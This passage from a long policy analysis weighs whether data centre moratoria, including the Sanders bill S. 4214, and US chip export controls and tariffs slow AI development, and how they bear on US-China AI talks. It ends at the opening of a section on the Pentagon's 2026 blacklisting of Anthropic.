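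Some of the assumptions could be badly wrong. Goldman's figures cover all data centres, and Asterisk puts AI's share of their work in 2025 at only about a quarter. New sites are probably much more devoted to AI than old ones. If all the growth in AI computing power had to come from new sites, the average state's ban would delay AI by about twice as long, or 11 to 22 hours. But progress also comes from better algorithms, which need no new building, and this would shorten the delay. An advocate could reasonably estimate 5 hours or 50, but it would be hard to justify an estimate of months for one ordinary state's ban.

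### Training, serving and displacement

Masley also expects little from these bans because he thinks developers train frontier models at perhaps a dozen campuses, often far from angry neighbours, and he knew of no ban that had stopped one of them. Most other AI data centres serve users. Bans on those would make AI slower and more expensive for the public and leave people with less understanding of what the models can do, while the models keep improving. He says this is a bad trade for someone worried about catastrophe.

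The largest Texas projects fit his argument. Stanciuc lists the 1,820-megawatt Stargate Frontier and the 6,400-megawatt Nexus Hubbard, which is meant mostly for Anthropic. Both are under construction, so Hinojosa's moratorium would not apply to them. Piqua is closer to a counterexample, because its voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's site. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) includes the city among those that approved an outright ban.

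The best reply to Masley is that selling chatbots is not the only reason developers need computers to run models. If AI agents now do part of the research, as Amodei believes, a shortage of machines to run them also slows the research. Revenue from customers also helps pay for training. A developer could protect its research for a few months by serving fewer customers, but it would lose income.

Developers can also build elsewhere. The AI Now Institute mentions a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. Nat Purser, a policy advocate who wrote Asterisk's article against the Sanders plan, cites Singapore, which paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because of limited land and energy. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The pause in one small country did not stop the region's growth,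 but it is unclear how much of the investment elsewhere it caused, because companies had other reasons to build in those countries.

In *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter dismisses the approach by comparing it to using zoning laws to make Elon Musk homeless, arguing that local opposition raises prices and AI companies can pay them. This argument works well for land, which is plentiful, but less well for electricity, which is scarcer and which Masley calls the most important bottleneck. He adds that when one county rejects a data centre, others usually compete for it.

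Places may compete less for data centres if many refuse them at once. Goldman estimates that states where Democratic victories could bring tighter rules have about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. A developer rejected by one of those states would be looking for power at the same time as many others, and a second rejection would delay it further. The AI Now Institute treats the movement of projects elsewhere, which most critics cite against local bans, as a reason for a federal ban.

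### What the Sanders bill would do

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), or S. 4214, is the federal bill that Sanders announced with Ocasio-Cortez in March. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts if they can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one rack of computers or use certain kinds of liquid cooling. Purser objects that ordinary cloud data centres can also have these features.

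The ban is much stricter than the state ones. Construction may not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites, whereas Hinojosa would let them finish. The ban also applies to "upgrading" existing AI data centres. The bill doesn't define that word either, but if it includes replacing old chips with better ones, American computing power would almost stop growing. The four-month figure in the table assumes that companies may keep installing better chips. If they couldn't, a one-year ban would set computing power back by about a year, though research would lose less because people would keep finding better algorithms.

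To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that together do all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release.
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers.
- The public shares in the wealth that AI companies generate.
- New data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills.
- New data centres do not harm the environment or worsen climate change.
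- Affected communities can approve or reject a data centre.
- Data centres receive no government subsidy.
- Data centres create union jobs with strong labour standards.

One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

A defence of the bill, *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill*, misreads this list. It presents the bill as a compromise because any one of eight kinds of law would lift the ban. But the bill joins its conditions with "and". A single law could end the ban only if it met every condition, which is a far harder bargain and makes the critics' charge that the bill is unrealistic more plausible. (Congress can always repeal its own laws, so a later majority could also end the ban and ignore the list.)

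Only the first condition directly addresses the danger that safety advocates fear. Under it, government reviewers would examine products before release, but a company could still build a dangerous model and use it internally without their approval.

The bill would ban exports of chips, and of products containing them, for use in AI data centres or large-scale AI work in any country without laws "comparable" to those on the list. Probably no country has laws covering everything on the list, so at first the ban would apply to allies as well as China. A developer blocked from building in Ohio could not simply ship the same chips to Malaysia, as it could under a state moratorium.

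The export clause matters to Masley, who says he could be wrong about the backlash if it builds towards a national moratorium with strict export controls to limit China's ability to catch up. He thinks such a moratorium might be good policy. The clause is also the defence's best answer to criticism such as Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), which calls blocking data centres a tempting shortcut. Jacobin's writer objects that the bill would push pollution overseas, and the defence says she overlooks the clause.

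The bill requires the energy secretary to publish quarterly reports on AI data centres, including their energy use, water use and finances. Congress could keep this requirement without the moratorium. The reports would not show which models companies were training, but they would help officials keep track of the buildings.

### The dispute over supporting the bans

Purser shares many of Sanders's worries but opposes his bill. She thinks it is too indirect, because it regulates buildings to limit compute and limits compute to hold back AI's abilities. Nuclear non-proliferation worked fairly well because bomb-makers need rare materials. Data centres need land, electricity, cooling, cables and chips, and she thinks governments can restrict only the most advanced chips with much success.

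One reader replied in Asterisk's comments that Purser had criticised a weaker plan than the bill Sanders introduced. The reader called the bill, with its export limits, "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". Purser agreed, and accepted that the bill would slow AI at least a little if it could pass. But she did not see why the United States should use its shrinking lead in chips to make other countries adopt American labour and environmental policies. She would rather use export controls separately, as a safety tool.

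The two also disagreed about Sanders's priorities. Purser had noticed that an earlier statement by Sanders began with electricity bills and the environment. The reader pointed to a later press release that began with the safety of humanity, and to the warnings about extinction at the start of the bill. The bill's eight conditions would have legal force, unlike those warnings, but only one concerns whether AI products are safe. Purser's argument is stronger, even if Sanders personally cares most about extinction.

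She wants Congress to regulate AI itself instead. It could give a public institute the power to test frontier models and assess their risks, and it could protect employees who report dangers. But these measures have fewer enthusiastic supporters than a ban on data centres. Another reader thought the bill could help build support for them, because people drawn to it by their electricity costs might listen to warnings about AI from someone who took that first concern seriously. The reader compared this to the campaign for more housing, which unites developers, young renters and some socialists despite their dislike of one another.

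The LessWrong post against Sanders's plan, published before the bill appeared, was more pessimistic about such alliances. Its writer suspected that Sanders chose to ban data centres rather than tax compute because many people already saw data centres as evil. Both the writer and Purser feared that safety would come to look like a left-wing cause, though Purser thought the bill might also push Republicans to think harder about AI.

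Events have since partly eased this worry. Abbott, a Republican, began the Texas freeze. Kelly Ayotte, New Hampshire's Republican governor, called for a moratorium and won re-election (Krueger, 2026, *The midterms weren't really about data centers*). But the issue is still partisan. President Trump said that communities which refuse data centres want to be backward and poor, and Democrats gained more from the backlash. Opposition to data centres in both parties also doesn't guarantee that both will support testing models.

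The LessWrong writer acknowledged that they might be wrong if a delay of 6 to 12 months were just long enough to leave the most important decisions to the president elected in 2028, whose approach to AI they expected to prefer. This is the strongest argument for a short delay that nobody uses for research, but it depends on who wins the election.

Masley fears that a moratorium lets politicians take credit for being tough on AI. Hinojosa's programme fits that fear, because the demands she campaigned on would not restrict the models themselves. Sanders is a counterexample, since six months after his moratorium bill, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced another to ban superintelligence. But Sanders was already worried about extinction, so his case is weak evidence of what an ordinary governor who wants credit for acting on AI would do.

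Beliefs about AI's environmental impact may also make people less willing to think about its abilities. Masley argues that someone who has heard that each prompt is shockingly wasteful finds it hard to believe the prompt is doing anything remarkable. Such a person might vote against a data centre but see no point in testing a model for dangerous abilities. A supporter of alliances can reply that the vote still helps, since it counts the same whether or not the voter thinks AI is powerful. That reply works for a ban, but much less well for the rules that Congress would have to write before lifting one.

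He also thinks it lucky that developers train frontier models on a few enormous campuses, which are easy to find. Bans could push developers into smaller buildings or other countries, where training would be harder to monitor. Several Ohio towns, for example, banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, so a developer could build just below the limit. This worry seems less urgent than the others, because splitting a frontier training run among dozens of small sites would probably be slow and expensive. S. 4214 would also make splitting a run harder, since it covers sites of any size that companies use for AI at scale.

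David Krueger, who founded a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, agrees that a moratorium on data centres isn't enough, but he wants an indefinite international pause on AI development, enforced through controls on AI chips. He and 26 other researchers propose that factories stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models. By their analysis, governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing AI chips.

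Krueger's plan would let people keep using today's AI while developers stopped training more powerful models, which is the reverse of the trade that Masley dislikes. It would be far harder to achieve than a county moratorium and, unlike S. 4214, it needs cooperation between governments. Krueger thinks voters already want a pause on AI itself, and can therefore treat the November votes as a beginning. Masley reads the polls as showing that most opponents are angry about data centres, and so has reason to fear that the votes are a distraction.

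### Whether to correct an ally's mistakes

Even if the bans worked, Masley would want safety advocates to correct false claims about water and energy. He began writing about the subject after adults spoke to him with great seriousness about the energy used by one AI prompt, which he compares to the energy used by ten Google searches. He says that avoiding a prompt to help the climate is like stopping a microwave a few seconds early. He later found that stories about data centres could be just as misleading. One famous headline led readers to think that a data centre's everyday water use had dried up local taps, but the article was about the site's construction.

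He bases his argument for honesty on how little anyone knows about advanced AI. He imagines someone in the 1930s who learns of the neutron and works out that nuclear weapons are possible. If that person wins support with tricks, people with rival theories have just as much excuse to do the same. Everyone ends up in hostile camps, too committed to change their minds when the weapons arrive. He thinks safety advocates are in a similar position because they could be wrong about which danger matters most and need other people to tell them if they are.

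Masley also worries that recruiting with bad statistics will bring in more people who don't check statistics, when AI safety depends on judging uncertain evidence. He says he knows of no AI safety group that spreads the false claims, and that nobody senior in the field has asked him to stop correcting them.

If safety advocates excuse spreading a false belief about water because it lowers the chance of extinction, people who fear totalitarian government, or losing a race with China, could excuse their own lies in the same way, and nobody could then trust any of them. The excuse also works only if the bans reduce the risk by a meaningful amount, and a delay of 5 to 10 hours per state is too small to justify damaging a reputation for honesty.

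It is harder to show that honesty helps advocates. One commenter on Masley's post supported him but struggled to argue that honesty helps in public debate, saying that people make up stories about effective altruists however careful they are. (Many safety advocates belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.) The commenter thought a record of being honest and right had more influence on experts and officials. If so, advocates who hope to write technical rules have more to lose from a false claim than those who only want to draw a crowd to a county meeting.

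Advocates can also acknowledge valid local complaints while being honest about mistaken ones. 财联社 reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centres to account for about half of the growth in American electricity demand over the next five years, with heavy pressure on the grids where they cluster. An advocate can therefore agree that a resident may have good reason to fear a higher electricity bill, even while correcting her about water. An advocate who then asks her to support the moratorium for the sake of AI safety should be equally honest that one county's ban will hardly delay dangerous AI.

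## Chip export controls and tariffs: effects on the race between the United States and China

A county's data centre ban delays AI by hours, and it slows American developers but not their Chinese rivals. American chip export controls are meant to slow Chinese developers instead, which is why some safety advocates who dismiss local bans take the controls seriously. American officials adopted the controls to hold back China's armed forces and technology companies, and at times to win trade concessions or raise money, rather than to prevent an AI catastrophe.

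Advanced AI chips are easier to control than most goods because few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with American, Dutch and Japanese machines. American law covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues export licences, can therefore block a sale from Taiwan to Shanghai.

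### Four years of changes

BIS rates chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The first controls, in October 2022, restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, to China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those chips too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400, half the new main limit of 4,800. The H20 is poor for training models, but its fast memory makes it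 good for running trained ones.

| Date | Change | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the best AI chips and for chipmaking machines | Chinese military use |
| October 2023 | Limits that caught the A800 and H800 | Gaps in the first rule |
| December 2024 | Limits on fast memory and more machines | Delaying China's advanced AI and its chip industry |
| January 2025 | Licences for AI chips worldwide (the "AI Diffusion Rule") | Keeping the most advanced AI in trusted hands |
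| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15% of revenue for the government | Keeping Chinese developers on American technology |
| January 2026 | H200 sales considered case by case, with a 25% payment | Security, jobs and the American lead |
| November 2026 | Licences for renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Evasion of the earlier rules |

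Officials' aims widened over time. In 2022 BIS stressed weapons and military computing, though Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had already said America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. By December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, BIS also wanted to delay China's advanced AI and impair its attempt to build its own chip industry.

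The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to what safety advocates want. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the rule's security obligations for approved data centres abroad and its limits on exporting unpublished model weights. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally repealed most of it in November 2026, including the limits on weights.

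### Security, sales and bargaining

Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion when the government stopped sales of its H20 chip to China in April 2025. Three months later the government relented, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States had made the H20 part of a deal over Chinese magnets and wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. The second reason is a kind of security argument, because Nvidia's sales in China take business from its Chinese competitor Huawei. But neither these reasons nor the revenue share makes the H20 less useful in a supercomputer.

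Trump made a larger bargain over the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by TPP. As *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) recounts, he announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to "approved customers" in China. The government would get 25 per cent of the revenue. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the chips would enter the United States before going to China, and that the government would charge a 25 per cent tariff on the way in. (The American constitution forbids taxes on exports.)

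The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse licences to export certain advanced AI chips to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes its move to case-by-case decisions under strict conditions. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

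Trade talks produced another concession. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms that those companies mostly own. Six weeks later, the bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put the change on hold as part of a truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. Any serious danger that the affiliates posed in September remained in November.

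Because of these reversals, the controls do worse on two of the four tests. Their legitimacy suffers, because a Chinese official has good reason to doubt that the rules are about security if Washington relaxes them in exchange for money or magnets. The coalition behind them also looks fragile, because a president can trade away what the security officials wanted. But a government that will trade the controls could in principle trade them for an agreement on AI safety.

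### The rules in December 2026

China can buy chips up to the H200's level if BIS grants a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed in November that the H200 was still the best chip on offer (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BIS said in June that companies headquartered in China need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026).

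Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips in another country even if it couldn't buy them, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November now requires a licence to supply chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

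Morrison Foerster put the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, in one data centre or in several that work together. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 in just under two months on 2,048 H800s, which have about the same TPP as H200s. With 750 chips, the same job would have taken about five months. Frontier models need far more computing power than V3 did, so the threshold is low enough to stop anyone from training one on rented chips without a licence.

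Serving users differs from training because a company can split the work among many small, unconnected sites. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Chinese developers may train models in China and serve users from abroad.

The same rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick thinks smugglers are likely to divert them. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, though the exporter has to report the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. The exemption makes sense if American companies are less likely to let chips reach China, but it also protects those companies from local competition.

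BIS adopted the rule in a hurry, using a procedure that let it skip the usual public comments beforehand (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It acted days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over reports of affairs, including one with a business associate at the Chinese company Megaspeed. The associate reportedly helped arrange $12 billion of chip deals, and some of the chips may have gone to China. House Democrats want records of an investigation in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

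The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than to the bureau's own parent, the Commerce Department. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Treasury Secretary Bessent also negotiates with China on trade and AI risks, which makes it easier to link export controls, trade and AI risks, for better or worse.

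### How far the controls have held China back

The controls should affect computing power first. Parrack estimates that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, added up the performance of known AI supercomputers and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the total and China 15 per cent, a fivefold gap. Their list covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide what they own. The two estimates use different methods, so they don't prove that the gap has grown.

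The gap between models is much smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how long Chinese models took to match each American advance on an index that combines the results of many tests. *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026) reports delays of between 4 and 14 months.

If compute grows 2.8-fold a year, as ronbodkin assumes, a country with a ninth of the leader's compute is about 26 months behind, but Chinese models were only about seven months behind. Chinese companies therefore seem to make up most of the difference in other ways, such as using published research, finding more efficient methods or copying American models. The comparison is rough, because a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much its best developer has. But it suggests that a further cut in China's chip supply would widen the gap between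 models much less than it would widen the gap in compute.

Some Chinese developers are short of computing power. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent at most. He said that serving customers used most of his team's computing power, while American companies devoted vast amounts of theirs to research for their next models.

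Smuggling has reduced the effect of the export controls. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) used press reports and other evidence to produce a central estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, though the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. SemiAnalysis now says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be enough power for roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including server and cooling. It is about 2 per cent of the capacity Goldman expected in all American data centres by the end of 2026, or 9 per cent of their AI capacity if a quarter of the total is for AI.

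The rental market mattered too. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. This suggests that the rule is affecting real customers, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers have permanently lost that much computing power. Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, and some customers may find chips elsewhere.

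Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, compared Huawei's published plans with Nvidia's and estimated that Huawei's chips would provide 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027. McGuire is a former official who favours the controls, and the forecast assumes that Huawei won't produce many more chips than its critics expect. Bessent also thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably "many years behind".

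### What China was already doing

China's policy of making its own chips began long before the American export controls of October 2022. China set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and adopted an industrial plan in 2015 that called for much greater self-sufficiency, and Huawei released its first AI chip for data centres in 2019. But American pressure had already contributed to the policy before the 2022 controls, since the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei from 2019.

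The different controls also have opposite effects on Huawei. When BIS blocks Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies buy more from Huawei, which gives it money and customers who help it improve its software. But when BIS blocks chipmaking machines and fast memory, Huawei has trouble meeting that demand. A safety advocate who worries about Chinese self-sufficiency therefore has a much better case against limits on chips than against limits on machines. China's third national chip fund, in 2024, was larger than the second, but the second was also larger than the first, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase was a reaction to the controls.

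If the controls caused China's drive to make its own chips, relaxing them should have weakened that drive. Relaxing them for the H20 and H200 was a rough test of this.

### China's limits on Nvidia chips

China discouraged companies from buying the H20 after its return. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain supposed security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied. They then urged companies to avoid it, and in September the Financial Times reported that they had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. According to Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, sources say* (2025), officials also ordered state-funded data centres that were less than 30 per cent complete to remove foreign chips.

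The H200 has sold poorly as well. In November 2026, Bessent described a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips. American delays and conditions may also have discouraged buyers, and Bessent had reason to present weak sales as a success for Trump's "very firm line". But the H20 followed the same pattern. China kept pursuing self-sufficiency when it could buy better chips, so it would probably continue some of that effort if the controls ended.

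These limits are protectionist, since they reserve part of the market for Huawei and other Chinese companies. They can also slow Chinese AI. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems, went back to Nvidia's chips for training, and had to postpone the release.

An American safety advocate might welcome the delay caused by making Chinese developers use Huawei's chips, since it widens the American lead without an American law for China to resent. But if Huawei's chips improve because developers have to use them, China will eventually be able to train frontier models on hardware that the United States can't cut off. An agreement to monitor AI chips would then need China's cooperation at its chip factories, and threatening to withhold American chips would no longer help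 the United States get it.

### Priority for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act was closer to plain protectionism. The measure, proposed by Republican senator Jim Banks, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version in December.

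Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that works on AI safety, supported the bill. Its president was Brad Carson, who also leads the super PAC that backed Valerie Foushee in North Carolina. Microsoft supported the bill publicly, and the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon supported it privately. Both companies buy many Nvidia chips and would have been served first, so they fit Yandle's account of bootleggers far better than the neighbours of a data centre do. The main opposition came from Nvidia and from David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, rather than from safety groups. Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist.

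The bill would have changed little if Nvidia was right. Otherwise, it would have moved chips from Chinese buyers to American ones without reducing the number made. That might widen the American lead, but it would also speed up American developers, so it would not delay AI progress. People who support chip controls because they think AI is advancing too fast would gain nothing from this unless American developers used their larger lead to take more care.

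About a month after Congress dropped Banks's proposal, a weaker version took effect in the rules for the H200, which let China buy more chips than before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American buyers. For each product, it also limits the total computing power exported to China to half of what American customers receive.

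### Tariffs on chips

Tariffs are the most obvious way protectionism could make AI more expensive in the United States, because most advanced chips come from Taiwan. But the 25 per cent tariff of January 2026 probably has almost no direct effect on the cost of American compute. Baker McKenzie says that it does not apply to chips that companies import to support America's technology supply chain, and Trump's proclamation exempts chips for American data centres. The tariff mainly collects the government's share of chip sales to China. Tariffs on steel, copper and electrical equipment can still make data centres more expensive.

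A tariff without exemptions would matter more. Suppose that chips make up 60 per cent of the cost of a new AI data centre. A 25 per cent tariff would add 15 per cent to the total if importers passed it all on, and a developer with a fixed budget could buy about 13 per cent less computing power. At a growth rate of 2.8-fold a year, it would take

ln(1.15) ÷ ln(2.8) ≈ 0.14 years, or about seven weeks,

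to make up the difference. This is about the same as the delay in computing power from a year-long ban in Texas. A tariff would slow American developers and leave Chinese ones alone, which is the worst case in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Developers could also avoid it by building abroad, where American inspectors would have less access.

### Talks on AI while the controls tightened

Some critics expect the controls to make cooperation on safety impossible, and Chinese officials resent them. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that more restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. They also claimed that Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was getting ahead.

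The two governments have nevertheless talked more about AI as the controls have tightened. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, seven months after BIS extended its export controls to the A800 and H800 chips. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start official talks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called these the first under Trump.

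A dispute over distillation could have stopped those talks. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several.

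Less than two weeks after the accusation, Bessent proposed that each country warn the other about AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion, although Beijing wanted to reopen the issue. China did not make reopening it a condition. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

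An even more direct test came on 19 November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule on rented chips took effect. Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in any major military decision. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on basic safeguards.

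So tighter controls do not always prevent talks. China had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly. It was the host, and the trade truce was due to end on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The controls could do more damage to talks when the two countries have less to gain from each other.

The agreements are also shallow. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel, which incidents count or what should happen after a warning. Bessent expected to discuss checks on advanced models before release, but China's public summary did not mention them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two sides could begin by exchanging limited technical information, but that distrust may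 hinder this. An agreement to slow down would need inspections, and neither government currently has to let the other inspect anything. There is little evidence so far on whether the controls make inspections harder to obtain.

### A lead to spend or a reason to race

Safety advocates who support the controls want America to have enough of a lead to slow down. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei argued that controls could decide whether only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI. A year later, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Purser sees the controls as a safety tool, and Krueger's plan for an international pause also relies on controlling chips. These advocates may want to keep the controls even if they think the government adopted them for the wrong reasons.

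Others fear that a lead won by hurting the other side is dangerous. Graylin and Triolo (2025) argue in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* that the controls have pushed China to develop its own technology and that the two countries should cooperate instead. In the race model, holding back the follower reduces the risk only if the follower doesn't become much more hostile. China could also conclude that an American offer to discuss safety is another attempt to keep it behind.

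The first argument depends on Americans using their lead to be cautious, and so far they have done little of that. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow down because doing so would help China catch up. Bessent likewise wants American companies to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. If a ninefold compute advantage does not make the government feel safe enough to slow down, it is hard to see why a tenfold one would. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of such caution, but the company chose it without the government.

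China's behaviour doesn't fit the second argument well. China discouraged purchases of the H20 after the United States had agreed to sell it, and joined a dialogue on AI risks while the controls were getting stricter. It would have bought more chips if it had wanted them above all, and it had good excuses to skip the September and November talks if resentment of the controls had decided its attitude to safety. But resentment could still affect things that outsiders can't see, such as how long Chinese developers test a model before using it.

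Two events would strengthen the case for the controls. One is an American law or agreement that makes developers slow down and that officials justify by pointing to the lead in chips. The other is an offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections of large data centres, followed by serious Chinese interest. Washington refused to negotiate over the controls in September, and nobody can tell whether they give it leverage until someone tries to use them that way.

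The critics' case would be stronger if Huawei's production rose well beyond McGuire's forecast, especially if the added chips went to customers who had lost access to Nvidia's. It would also be stronger if Chinese developers dropped safety tests and cited American restrictions as the reason, or if Chinese officials stopped attending the dialogue after the February deadline for rented chips and said they had left because of the rule. If the officials cited Taiwan or tariffs instead, the controls would be a less likely cause.

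## State power over AI models: the June 2026 order against Anthropic and China's content rules

Limits on chips and data centres affect what developers can build, but governments can also restrict finished models. In June 2026, the United States made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks. China has regulated what content AI models may produce since 2023. Neither government was mainly trying to stop AI from escaping human control, but both used powers that many safety advocates want governments to have.

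### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the government began over military use of Claude, its family of models. Anthropic let the military use Claude, but its contracts prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his staff to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion.

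The next day Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, which reached conflicting results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government in August. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model.

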